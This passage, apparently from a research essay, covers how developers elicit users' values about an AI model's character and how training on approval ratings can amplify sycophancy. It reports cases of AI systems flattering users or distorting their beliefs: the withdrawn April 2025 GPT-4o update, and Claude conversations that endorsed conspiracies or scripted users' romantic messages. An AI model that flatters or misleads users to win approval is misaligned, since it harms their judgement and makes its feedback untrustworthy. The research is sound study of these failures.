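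When people have no answer, the interviewer can ask what would happen if the attribute were missing, which is called negative laddering. It also helps to ask about a particular situation. If the subject becomes too personal, the interviewer can talk about what other people might feel, or return to it later. (Reynolds and Gutman mention a third option, which they call the most dangerous: the interviewer confesses something personal, usually made up.)

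In an invented example, the pottery teacher says of the chatbot that praised her letter, "I like that it is friendly." The interviewer asks why that matters, and she says she isn't embarrassed to ask it basic questions, such as what "match funding" means. That matters because she would otherwise guess when filling in forms. She wants to get the forms right so that she can run her class without relying on her sister for the paperwork.

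The interviewer now asks a negative question, whether a brisk chatbot would suit her if it explained every unfamiliar term before she had to ask. She thinks it would suit her just as well. If she is right, she needs a way to learn the basics without embarrassment, and clear explanations could provide that without any friendliness. If she had said that the friendly tone cheers her up after a long day, clear explanations could not replace it.

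A developer should treat this ladder as a guess to test. Asking "why" repeatedly encourages people to give plausible reasons, as Nisbett and Wilson's subjects did, and a persistent interviewer could probably lead almost anyone to a value. Reynolds and Gutman believe that people discover their reasons this way, but some may invent them. To find out, the developer could give the teacher the brisk model for a few weeks and see whether she still asks it basic questions.

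AI can also conduct these interviews. In *LadderTeam* (Aithal and Kotz, 2026), one AI agent asks users about a piece of software while another checks that the questions stay on topic. In 216 simulated interviews, the system reached the scripted answer 81% of the time. It did better with simulated users scripted to be reluctant (86%) than with terse ones (76%). Real users are harder to interview because they may not have a settled answer.

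### Value-elicitation interviews

Laddering shows why someone cares about a trait, but a value such as "independence" gives a model little guidance on what to write. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes an interview that ends with more specific instructions. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, the paper defines values as criteria that people use in making choices and that are not merely a means to something else. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend might check that it is open, which is only a means to eating there, and that it allows an intimate conversation, which they care about for its own sake.

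GPT-4 conducted the interviews. It usually started by asking what people paid attention to when they acted on the value they had named. If they answered with a slogan or a rule, it could ask what good the rule was meant to protect. If they were stuck, it could ask about a time when they had lived by the value, or about someone they admired and what that person would look for. After checking that the things people paid attention to mattered for their own sake, it wrote a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of those things. People could edit the card until they were satisfied.

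This procedure separates different meanings of the same word. For example, "honesty" produced several cards, including one about matching claims to the strength of the evidence, another about how a listener might misunderstand, and a third about whether words feel true to the speaker. A model could follow the first by stating its uncertainty and the second by choosing its wording carefully. The third is hard to turn into advice for a chatbot because it describes bodily sensations of openness or constriction.

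The pottery teacher might first say "it should be honest" and then remember telling a student that a pot would crack in the kiln. Suppose she says she was looking for faults the student still had time to fix. By that standard, a model should point out the missing budget before she sends the letter. After she has sent it, the model may have less reason to criticise the second paragraph.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on 500 Americans chosen to represent the country by age, sex and politics. Each person considered how a chatbot should answer one of three difficult messages, about abortion, a disobedient child or the weapons used in the January 6 riot. The process took a median of 15 minutes, and 97% of people produced a values card. Participants then read stories by GPT-4 in which someone moved from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. The researchers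 used these judgements to build a map of which values people considered wiser in which situations.

Afterwards, 89.1% felt that the process had represented them well. This is encouraging, especially as people whose first messages sounded ideological felt just as well represented as the others. But GPT-4 had written the cards and the stories, and the researchers acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. People may also recognise themselves in a well-written description that is only partly right. The researchers had not yet tested whether users would prefer a model trained on the results.

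### A portrait from a month of conversation

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) offers a way to examine that last possibility. Twenty people in their twenties, recruited through personal and professional contacts, texted for about a month with Day, a chatbot that ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and behaved like a friend. Each sent about 160 messages on average, on subjects such as work, hobbies and dinner plans. Day's instructions didn't mention values.

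In a two-hour interview, the participants then examined what an AI had inferred from their messages. It had mapped the topics they discussed, written answers in their voice and charted how much they cared about 19 values, such as achievement, tradition and protecting nature. For comparison, they had also completed a standard 57-question survey on the same values. By the end, 13 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values.

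People's conviction that a description fits them is weak evidence that it does. In the 1940s, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave every student in a class the same personality sketch, supposedly based on a test each had taken, and on average they rated its accuracy above 4 out of 5. But Yun and colleagues' participants did distinguish between answers when they rated how closely each one resembled them, without knowing how the AI had produced it. On questions they had written themselves, such as what love means to them, answers based on their chats averaged 4.83 out of 6, compared with 3.70 for answers based on random values and 2.27 for answers designed to express their opposite. The AI had captured something about them, though vague, agreeable answers also received middling scores.

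The value charts were less accurate. When the AI filled in the survey on a participant's behalf, it matched the participant's answer exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point, on a six-point scale, 63.6% of the time. The second figure overstates the AI's accuracy, because two people picking numbers at random would be within a point of each other 44% of the time, and always guessing a popular answer could do even better. On the value of developing one's own ideas, the AI came within a point 75% of the time, but its agreement with participants was only 0.01 on a measure that corrects for chance. When participants compared the two charts without labels, 15 of the 20 thought their own survey represented them better.

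Some participants changed their minds when they read the AI's reasons. One man had given the security and stability of his country 5 out of 6. The AI gave it 2 because he had never mentioned it, and he began to think the AI was right. The AI's inference was poor, and a developer could make the same mistake by assuming that users who never mention honesty don't care about it. Other explanations didn't persuade participants. One who had rated wealth as important laughed when the AI cited his cheap kebab lunch as evidence that it wasn't.

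The survey was also an imperfect measure of people's values. One woman realised she had misread some of its questions. Another had said she cared a lot about nature, but accepted the AI's lower score as fair because she did little to protect it.

The portrait was partly accurate, but the participants' conviction doesn't show how accurate it was. It may not have been exactly flattering, since several people felt exposed and one resolved to stop starting sentences with filler words. Personal detail and fluent reasoning seem to have persuaded people at least as much as praise did. Yun and colleagues distinguish perceived from actual alignment, and warn that a system could use apparent understanding to steer people, which they call "weaponized empathy". A stricter test would include an unlabelled portrait based on another participant's chats. If people found it almost as convincing as their own,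 their approval would be weak evidence of accuracy.

### How much a trait counts in a choice

Asking people is a good way to find the words they use for a model's character. "It doesn't judge me" is more precise than "it is friendly", and a developer can write two replies that differ mainly in how judgmental they are. In interviews, people also give reasons for their preferences, which can then be tested. They can also describe a model that doesn't exist, which can reveal needs that no current model meets.

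Asking doesn't reveal how much a trait counts when someone chooses between real replies. The 49% who requested truthfulness might give up a little of it for a friendlier tone, or none at all. Even if people could report their priorities perfectly, those priorities alone wouldn't predict their choices. Suppose someone's preference for model A over model B follows this rule:

preference for A = 10 × (A's lead in truthfulness) + 2 × (A's lead in friendliness)

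The leads are the differences the user perceives, in points. If the two models seem equally truthful and A seems three points friendlier, the total is 10 × 0 + 2 × 3 = 6, so friendliness decides the choice even though this user would be right to call truthfulness five times as important.

Users often can't tell which reply is more truthful. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the PRISM conversations and found 12 responses that made factual claims, 9 of which contained at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the reply with the most mistakes. Two cases can't show how often this happens, and these users may well have wanted the truth but missed the errors. Another user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model on that subject until it made something up. This user knew enough to check the replies, so truthfulness could affect their choice.

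## Stated priorities compared with actual choices

To find out how much a trait affects people's choices, researchers need to know both what people say they value and what the same people choose. Three recent studies collected both. The largest uses PRISM, the dataset whose free-text answers Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed. The other two, one on AI help with email and one on choices between lotteries, don't concern a model's character, but they test whether people can report their own preferences.

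### What people rewarded in PRISM

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected the data for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* in late 2023. Before talking to any model, participants used sliders to show how important they thought attributes such as being factual, being safe and reflecting their own values were. They then wrote to the models about subjects of their choice. Up to four of the 21 models answered each opening message, and participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100. After the conversation, they rated how well their favourite opening answer had done on the same attributes and how much each attribute had counted in its favour.

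A researcher can check whether someone who puts safety first in a survey goes on to reward safe answers. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the importance people gave an attribute in the survey and the reasons they later gave for particular choices. The team thought the conversations, the models or the task design might be responsible.

The survey answers don't distinguish between people very well. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average importance rating was 90 for helpfulness, 89 for factuality and 87 for good writing. Opinions differed much more on whether a model should reflect the user's values, which received an average rating of 54.

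Chen and colleagues went back to the ratings that 1,396 people gave to 29,347 replies. They estimated how much weight people gave to features such as length by comparing replies to the same message. Suppose someone asks for a quick vegetarian dinner, and three models answer in 30, 45 and 60 words. The person scores the answers 50, 58 and 66, so every 15 extra words go with 8 extra points. A generous rater or an easy question can't explain the difference, because the person and the message are the same each time. A harsher rater might score the same answers 20, 28 and 36, but the weight on length would still be 8 points for every 15 words.

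The longest answer might also have had the best recipe. One message can't separate the two explanations, but thousands of messages can go some way towards it, because long answers are sometimes relevant and sometimes not. In simplified form, the equation that Chen and colleagues fitted to all the ratings is:

score = average for that message + (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

It also adjusts for which model wrote the reply and where the reply appeared on the screen. The table gives some of the weights. Each one is the change in score when a feature increases by one standard deviation, which is roughly a typical difference between replies to the same message.

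| Feature of the reply | Did the survey ask about it? | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the message | Yes, as helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | No | −2.14 |
| Lists, headings and bold text | No | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Yes, as good writing | +1.58 |
| Positive sentiment | No | +0.19 |
| Phrases of praise or validation | No | +0.09 |
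| Cautions and caveats | Yes, as safety | +0.05 |

Length had the largest weight, although it wasn't in the survey. This doesn't show that people want long replies in general. Kirk and colleagues had told the models to use no more than 50 words, partly to stop length from influencing the ratings, and about one reply in eight ended mid-sentence, so a few more words could complete an answer. Nobody varied length alone, either, so longer replies may have been better in ways the equation didn't include. When people compared two replies from the same model later in a conversation, the weight on length was still positive but fell to 1.84.

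The figure for praise is the most relevant to character, and it is nearly zero. Chen and colleagues counted phrases such as "great question" and "you are right". They also found no sign that some people consistently rewarded these phrases while others penalized them, a split that the average could have hidden. The result suggests that stock compliments did little to make people prefer a short reply in 2023. It is weak evidence about sycophancy, which can't be identified by counting phrases.

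### When priorities matched ratings

To compare these weights with the survey, Chen and colleagues let each weight vary with what a person had said:

weight = average weight + γ × stated importance

Here stated importance is relative to the person's other answers, so someone who rated everything at 95 counts as having no particular priorities. If γ is positive, people who say an attribute matters more also reward it more. If γ is zero, the survey doesn't help predict the weight.

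The answer depended on how the researchers measured the attributes. They first used features a computer could count, which were numbers and capitalised words for factuality, and phrases such as "be careful" for safety. With these measures, γ averaged 0.00. They then averaged other participants' opinions of how factual, safe or creative each model's replies were. The person doing the rating never saw these averages. With this measure, γ was 0.85, meaning that people who cared more about an attribute gave relatively higher scores to models that others thought were good at it.

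The seven averages rose and fell together across models (mean correlation 0.92), so the match could have reflected some models being better at everything. When Chen and colleagues removed this general quality, a smaller match remained (0.29). It disappeared when they paired each priority with the wrong attribute, such as safety with creativity. The priorities were therefore specific to their attributes, but only weakly related to the scores people gave. A person whose priority for an attribute was one standard deviation higher gave less than one extra point out of 100 for a comparable difference between models.

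The computer's counts were poor measures of what people noticed. Replies with more numbers and names seemed barely more factual to readers, while longer replies did seem more factual. Someone who says they want facts and then rewards length may therefore be acting consistently, because they take the longer reply to be more factual. In the lens model, length is a cue from which readers form an impression of factuality.

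People's own comments were more informative about length. Chen and colleagues searched the few sentences of feedback people wrote after each conversation and found that 7% of people had asked at least once for something shorter and 24% for something longer or more detailed. The real figures are probably higher, because the search missed most indirect requests. The researchers estimated that someone who asked for shorter replies in half of their other conversations gave length about 3 points less weight than someone who never raised the subject. This also held when they used only comments from earlier conversations. The relative priorities from the survey didn't predict the weight on length.

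A request for a shorter reply didn't predict how much weight the person gave length when scoring that conversation. This may be because people were commenting on the whole conversation, while the weight came from at most four opening replies. A complaint about length is therefore better evidence of a person's general taste than of why they scored a particular reply as they did.

### Knowing that people differ without knowing how

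Developers could use this information to tailor a model to each user if it helped predict which replies that person prefers. Chen and colleagues tested this by predicting which of two replies a person would score higher. A model of what people in general prefer got 65.8% of pairs right. Adding the survey priorities didn't improve this. The best additions, one of which was the written feedback, raised it by 0.13 percentage points, or about one more correct pair in every 800. A better statistical method, with no personal information, raised it by 1.11 points. Adding demographics and experience with AI made predictions worse. Chen and colleagues note that *PRISM-X* (2026) also found only marginal gains from fine-tuning on one person's preferences.

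Yet people did seem to differ. On a standardised scale, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation between people of 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, roughly one person in eleven would prefer the shorter reply, other things being equal. It is hard to identify those people, because half of the participants had six conversations or fewer. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights separately from two random halves of their conversations, the correlation between the two sets of estimates was only about 0.02. Six conversations gave equally poor results in a simulation where people had stable tastes of the size they had estimated.

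A poor prediction from a short history is therefore weak evidence that someone has no stable preference. The reasons people gave for their choices were much more stable from one half to the other, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.76. Some of that stability may come from settled ideas of what a good reply is, and some from habits in using a slider.

### Urgency and effort

A smaller study suggests that people know their own preferences much less well. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people who regularly handle email at work when they would want an AI to draft a message for them. The 16 scenarios, set in the working life of a project manager, varied four factors: whether the request was urgent, whether it took a lot of effort to answer, whether the sender was important, and whether the request was routine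 or new. Each person saw 15 pairs of scenarios, chose the one in each pair for which they would rather have a draft, and gave a reason. They then ranked the four factors.

On average, people ranked urgency first. But across the 750 choices, urgency had no relationship with how strongly people preferred to have help. Effort had the strongest relationship, with a correlation of 0.60.

Lai and colleagues then turned these findings into rules for predicting the choices. Each rule gives a scenario points for its features and predicts that people will want help with the higher-scoring scenario. The rule based on people's statements gives 40 points for urgency, 30 for effort, 20 for an important sender and 10 for a routine request. The rule based on behaviour gives 0, 55, 22.5 and 22.5 for the same features. If one email is urgent but easy and the other is laborious but can wait, and they are otherwise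 alike, the first rule predicts that people will want help with the urgent one, by 40 points to 30, and the second predicts the laborious one, by 55 to 0.

The statement rule was right 57.7% of the time and the behaviour rule 61.3%. A rule that gave all four factors equal points was right 58.9% of the time, so using the survey seemed worse than having no information about priorities.

These data do show a gap, but it is small, at about 27 of 750 choices. The comparison also favours behaviour, because Lai and colleagues took the behavioural weights from the same choices they then used those weights to predict. The rule based on people's statements makes the difference between urgency and effort larger than people said it was. Their average ranks were nearly equal, at 2.06 for urgency and 2.18 for effort, but the rule gave urgency a third more points.

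Sixteen scenarios are also very few. With that number, an estimated correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation of roughly 0.5 in either direction, and a single scenario can greatly affect the result. In one of the urgent, easy requests, for example, a colleague needs a slide deck sent again before a call that starts in a few minutes. There is nothing to draft, so people are unlikely to choose AI help for it, even if they want help when they are in a hurry. Someone who says that urgency matters may be imagining a long report due tonight.

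The reasons people gave at the time matched their choices better than their final ranking did. Urgency was the most common single reason, at 20%, but effort accounted for 28% in total, with 15% of the reasons mentioning that a message was complex to write and 13% that it was too simple to need AI. When people looked back at the end, 66% mentioned urgency and only 32% mentioned effort as such, though others referred to complexity or length. Lai and colleagues suggest that urgent emails are easier to remember, and that "I was short of time" sounds more professional than "I didn't want to do the work." The result supports Newell and Shanks's advice to ask about a judgement as soon as possible after it is made.

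### Showing an agent or telling it

Rankings and sliders give people little room to explain themselves. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) let people write freely and paid them according to the results. First, 267 Americans each made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, such as a guaranteed prize or a chance at a larger one. With those choices still in view, they then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose lotteries for them. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves, not knowing that the researchers would use these to check the agent.

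An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 correctly predicted 74% of a person's new choices when given only their first 13. Another agent, given only the written instructions, predicted 71%. An agent with no information about the person predicted 65%, since some lotteries are better for almost anyone. The instructions therefore improved on that baseline by about two thirds as much as the 13 choices did. Two choices were enough to match the instructions, provided they came from the more difficult pairs.

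Ellis and Huang think that people struggled to put their preferences into words. To test this, they had Claude read each person's 13 choices and write the instructions instead. An agent following Claude's instructions predicted 73% of choices, which was statistically as good as an agent that saw the 13 choices themselves. Written instructions can therefore contain the useful information, though people's own often didn't. People's instructions averaged 239 characters and Claude's averaged 1,546. When GPT-5.4 was both writer and agent, its instructions did no better than people's (71%), so the writer's skill matters for AI models too.

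Individual results varied a lot around the averages. Choices worked better for 46% of people, instructions worked better for 28%, and the two worked equally well for the rest. Participants also picked which of the two agents should choose for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the one that predicted them better, which is not reliably more than the 50% expected from guessing. Most had picked the agent they believed was at least as good, so the mistake was in judging which agent was better. That mistake is understandable, because the average difference was less than half a question out of 13.

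Choosing between lotteries is very different from judging an AI model's character. The prizes and odds were on the screen, so the person and the agent had the same facts, but nobody has a comparable list of what makes a reply tactful. Ellis and Huang could also treat a person's own later choice as the right answer, which is harder to justify for character. An agent that learned from the pottery teacher's thumbs-up would give her more praise, which she might not want on reflection. The researchers acknowledge that when stated and revealed preferences differ because people favour the present or want to look good, it may be unclear which preference is the true one.

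When the models received choices and instructions that pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. If this difference extends to conversation, a user who asks for candour but rewards praise could get different treatment from the two models.

### Do people lack self-knowledge, or do surveys ask the wrong questions?

One explanation for these results is that people know a fair amount about what drives their choices, but survey questions are written at the wrong level of detail. Researchers ask how much someone values "factual" replies, then look for a match with something they can count in the text. Chen and colleagues call this problem measurement mismatch. Lai and colleagues come close to the stronger conclusion that people don't know what drives their choices, and recommend that systems learn from behaviour instead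 of from settings pages.

If people simply lacked self-knowledge, their stated priorities should not match their ratings, however researchers measured the attributes. But in PRISM, the two matched when researchers measured the attributes by other people's impressions. Comments about length, which is concrete, also matched how people treated length. Both results favour the modest explanation, as does the email study, where people used several different words to describe effort but only one, "urgent", to describe urgency.

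But averaging many people's impressions also gives a steadier measure than counting words in a single reply, which may explain some of the improvement. Chen and colleagues tried a third measure, which combined all the countable features according to how well they predicted people's impressions. Its result, 0.33, fell between the other two and was not statistically distinguishable from either. So there is good evidence that the way of measuring matters, but weaker evidence that level of detail is the reason.

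Mismatch also doesn't explain everything in the other two studies. Lai and colleagues asked people to rank the same factors that the scenarios were built from. Ellis and Huang's participants could see their own choices while they wrote, but still left out things that Claude could find in the same 13 choices. People seem to have some difficulty knowing or expressing their preferences even when asked the right question. In the lottery study, this difficulty accounted for a loss of about three percentage points, which is too small to justify ignoring what people say.

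People's preferences also vary from one conversation to another. In PRISM, when the subject was controversial, length counted for more and refusals counted less against a reply. A single rating of how important it is that the model answers fully would therefore be wrong for some conversations, even if the person giving it had perfect self-knowledge.

A developer who wants to know how much candour users want would probably do better to ask about a specific situation than about how important honesty is. The developer could ask, "If you ask only for a spelling check and the model notices that your letter has no budget, should it tell you?" People can picture this situation, and a researcher can compare their answers with what they choose when it happens.

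### Varying several traits at once

None of the three studies varied a model's character, and in ordinary replies its traits appear together. Conjoint analysis separates their effects by varying several traits independently. *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) traces the method to mathematical psychology and market research. The researcher lists a product's attributes and the possible levels of each, then asks people to choose between products that combine the levels in different ways. In the standard design that *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) describes, the researcher picks the combinations at random.

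The email study applied much the same idea to situations instead of products. To study what users value in a model's character, a researcher could start with a draft letter that has a serious gap, like the pottery teacher's, and prepare replies that vary in four ways.

| Trait | First level | Second level |
|---|---|---|
| Candour | Points out the missing budget | Mentions only small corrections |
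| Praise | No more than the draft deserves | More than the draft deserves |
| Warmth | Friendly | Neutral |
| Length | About 100 words | About 200 words |

This gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible replies. Each person sees several random pairs and picks the reply they would rather receive from each. Because the levels are assigned at random, the friendly replies are on average just as long, candid and flattering as the neutral ones. If people choose 56% of the friendly replies and 44% of the neutral ones, warmth raises a reply's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points.

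The method can also show whether one trait changes the value of another. Suppose people chose the replies at these rates:

| | Friendly | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Points out the missing budget | 60% | 41% |
| Mentions only small corrections | 52% | 47% |

In this invented case, the friendly candid reply is the most popular of the four and the neutral candid reply is the least popular. On average, the candid replies win 50.5% of the time and the others 49.5%, so a developer who looked only at the averages would see little effect of candour and miss that people welcomed criticism when it was kindly worded.

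Writing the replies would take some work. A model told to be friendlier may also become longer or more complimentary, so people who don't know the purpose of the study should check that each reply differs only as intended. Some combinations are hard to write convincingly, such as overpraising a letter while pointing out that it lacks a budget. One letter wouldn't be enough, for the same reason that 16 emails weren't. The researcher would need dozens of drafts, including some with nothing seriously wrong, where candid feedback would also be praise.

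Angermayr, Neuendorf and Scherr (2026), in *Patient-Centered Communication Preferences in AI-Powered Mental Health Chatbots*, used the method to study something close to character. They first asked 414 people which ways of communicating mattered most and least when seeking mental-health advice, and kept six. Another 268 people then chose between chatbots that combined these six features differently. They most wanted a chatbot that both listened reflectively, showing that it had understood what the person said, and asked about several symptoms. A survey could have found that people like each of these features, but the choices showed that people still wanted both when they had to trade features off against one another.

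Choosing between described chatbots is still a kind of stated preference, because nobody has to live with the chatbot they choose. *Women's Preferences and Willingness to Pay for AI Chatbots in Women's Health* describes its own use of the method this way. Such choices can still be accurate. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compared people's choices between hypothetical immigrants with real decisions about who should become a citizen. When people judged two immigrants side by side, the estimated effects were within 2 percentage points of the real ones on average. But a list of facts about an applicant resembles a real application more than the words "friendly and candid" resemble a conversation, so showing people the replies themselves would be safer for studying a model's character.

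The same experiment could help settle the question about self-knowledge. Chen and colleagues propose asking people about the same qualities in both abstract and concrete terms before they see any replies. The researcher could ask half the participants how important honesty is, and the other half whether a model should mention a missing budget unprompted. If only the concrete answers predicted whether people chose the candid replies, the problem would be that the abstract question was too broad. If neither did, poor self-knowledge would look like the bigger problem, at least for people judging a stranger's letter. The researcher could then repeat the test with drafts that participants had written and were about to send, since criticism is easier to welcome when it is about someone else's work.

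## Approval ratings and what happens when they train a model

Each rating is a small choice, and developers can collect millions of them without asking users to explain their preferences. If developers train a model on these ratings, anything users rewarded by mistake may become part of its character.

Suppose the pottery teacher has a new draft and gets two replies to it, and someone can measure how helpful and how flattering each reply is on scales from 0 to 10. Reply A scores 6 for helpfulness and 1 for flattery. Reply B scores 5 and 4. Users value help, but they also like flattery, half as much:

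rating = helpfulness + 0.5 × flattery

A gets 6 + 0.5 = 6.5 and B gets 5 + 2 = 7.0. Under the formula preference models use, B's lead of 0.5 means people pick B about 62% of the time. Training on these comparisons makes replies like B more likely.

At B, the model has lost only one point of helpfulness, but training can continue. The table shows what happens if the model can keep trading one point of helpfulness for three of flattery.

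| Reply | Helpfulness | Flattery | Rating | Chance that users prefer it to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 6.5 | – |
| B | 5 | 4 | 7.0 | 62% |
| C | 4 | 7 | 7.5 | 73% |
| D | 3 | 10 | 8.0 | 82% |

D is half as helpful as A, yet users pick it 82% of the time. A developer who looked only at the ratings would see steady improvement.

The result depends on how easy flattery is to increase. With these weights, the trade raises the rating if each lost point of helpfulness brings more than two points of flattery. If it brought only one, the first step would lower the rating from 6.5 to 6.0, and training would move away from flattery. In practice, flattery is probably easier to increase than helpfulness. A model can add "this is a strong letter" to any reply, but to be more helpful it has to work out what the letter lacks. Even without a direct trade-off, if the same amount of training could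 add either 0.2 points of helpfulness or one point of flattery, flattery would raise the rating by 0.5 and helpfulness by only 0.2.

### From a slight preference to a habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the mathematics of this process. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training on people's judgements.) For two replies, their account of an ideally trained model comes down to this:

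odds of B over A after training = odds before training × exp(k × (score B − score A))

Here k measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores, rather than keeping the model close to what it was. If the model wrote A and B equally often before training and B's score is 0.5 higher, it will write B 62% of the time when k is 1, 88% when k is 4 and 99% when k is 10. Training on ratings from people who split 62 to 38 can therefore produce a model that flatters nearly everyone.

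Training pushes the model towards replies with higher scores, so it amplifies any bias already in the scores rather than creating one. Shapira and colleagues prove that when a user believes something false, training makes the model agree more often only if agreeing replies have an advantage in the scores. Under gentle training, this advantage depends on the average scores. Under strong training, a few agreeing replies with very high scores can outweigh a higher average score for replies that correct the user.

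To see how common such a tilt is, they took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available preference models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average.

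They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N sampling. Choosing from more replies selects more strongly for whatever the preference model rewards. As the number of replies grew, the chosen reply became more sycophantic on questions where the scores favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the rest, which were the majority. Training on preferences can therefore also teach a model to correct people.

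*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reported that people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for its truthfulness. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may find agreement supportive, or may share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes contribute to the bias, it should be worst when people rate replies to their own messages, as they always do with thumbs ratings. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested this.

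### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of feedback, changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI says one change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

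Giving the thumbs signal more weight can make training encourage flattery, even if users' tastes stay the same. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary signal subtracts 0.4 for each point of flattery and the thumbs signal adds 0.5. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, an extra point of flattery changes the total reward by −0.32 + 0.10 = −0.22, so training discourages it. If the two signals have equal weight, the change is −0.20 + 0.25 = +0.05, so training encourages it.

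OpenAI's automated tests of the new model looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model on the strength of the favourable results, despite the testers' vague unease.

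The A/B test was poorly suited to catching flattery because it relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of rating OpenAI had just used to train the model. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would have done well on the test.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and other signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

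In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account on 2 May, it promised that problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, could block a launch even if OpenAI could not measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. The company also planned to let volunteers try some models before release.

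OpenAI diagnosed its own mistake within days and said only that the changes "may have played a part" in the sycophancy. It gives no results for the same update without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so its account makes the ratings a plausible cause without showing how much they contributed.

### Who leaves a rating

Users rarely click the rating buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) covers nine weeks in which 372 people used Cider Chat, a chat tool for programmers. They rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%.

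Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are mostly very pleased or very annoyed, according to *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026). For example, a model might satisfy 900 of 1,000 users. If 1% of the satisfied users click thumbs-up and 9% of the dissatisfied ones click thumbs-down, the developer receives nine of each, and the model appears to have satisfied half its users instead of 90%. In the paper's simulations, a plain average of the ratings differed from the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points.

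That kind of error matters less if it affects two models equally, because the developer can still see which is better. It matters more if the models attract different raters, or if people rate some kinds of conversation more readily than others.

Developers can also look for a signal with a clearer meaning. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training on "Love Reactions", a heart emoji that users could attach to a reply. The researchers chose it because hearts were common enough to train on, unambiguously positive, and correlated with longer-term measures such as whether users kept coming back. But users may be responding to the wrong thing, since they seem more likely to give a heart to a reply that moved them than to a correct spreadsheet formula.

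### Approval of conversations that could mislead

Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations with Claude that could "disempower" users by distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their moral judgement with the AI's, or leading them to hand over decisions that ought to reflect their own values. In some, Claude agreed that the user was the target of a conspiracy. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages for users and told them when to send them.

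An AI classifier examined 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common severe problem, the potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300. Counting moderate cases as well as severe ones, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had the potential for some kind of problem, compared with under 1% of those on software.

Sharma and colleagues analyzed a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of disempowering potential, the share of thumbs-up ratings was above the sample average. The pattern held within subject areas, so it was not simply a result of people rating personal conversations more kindly than technical ones.

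The researchers also looked for signs that this potential had been realized. Such signs were rare in the December sample, where 0.048% of conversations showed someone adopting a distorted belief and 0.018% showed someone acting against their own values. In the rated sample, conversations in which users had adopted a false belief still got more thumbs-up than average. Those in which users had acted against their values, or accepted a moral judgement that wasn't really theirs, got substantially fewer.

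Regret probably explains the difference. Someone who sends a message Claude drafted and then comes back to say "it wasn't me" knows something went wrong, while someone whom Claude has persuaded of a conspiracy does not. The low ratings also come partly from the method, since the classifier used expressions of regret to identify some of these cases. Ratings can therefore reflect harm when users recognise it and return to the same conversation, but many will do neither.

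The comparison is also limited because each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. A user who asks "am I wrong?" forty times and gets a verdict each time might have liked it if Claude had asked what they thought.

The mix of raters also changed. Disempowering potential became more common in the rated conversations over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. One possibility is that as models made fewer basic errors, fewer people left ratings to complain about them, so personal conversations made up a larger share of those rated. A developer who compares this year's approval rate with last year's may be comparing ratings from different groups of people.

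Models like Claude are not trained directly on raw thumbs ratings, so the researchers tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 conversations designed to tempt a model into a disempowering answer, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each, and used best-of-N sampling to see which replies the preference model would select. Letting it choose from more replies did not much change how often the selected reply was disempowering.

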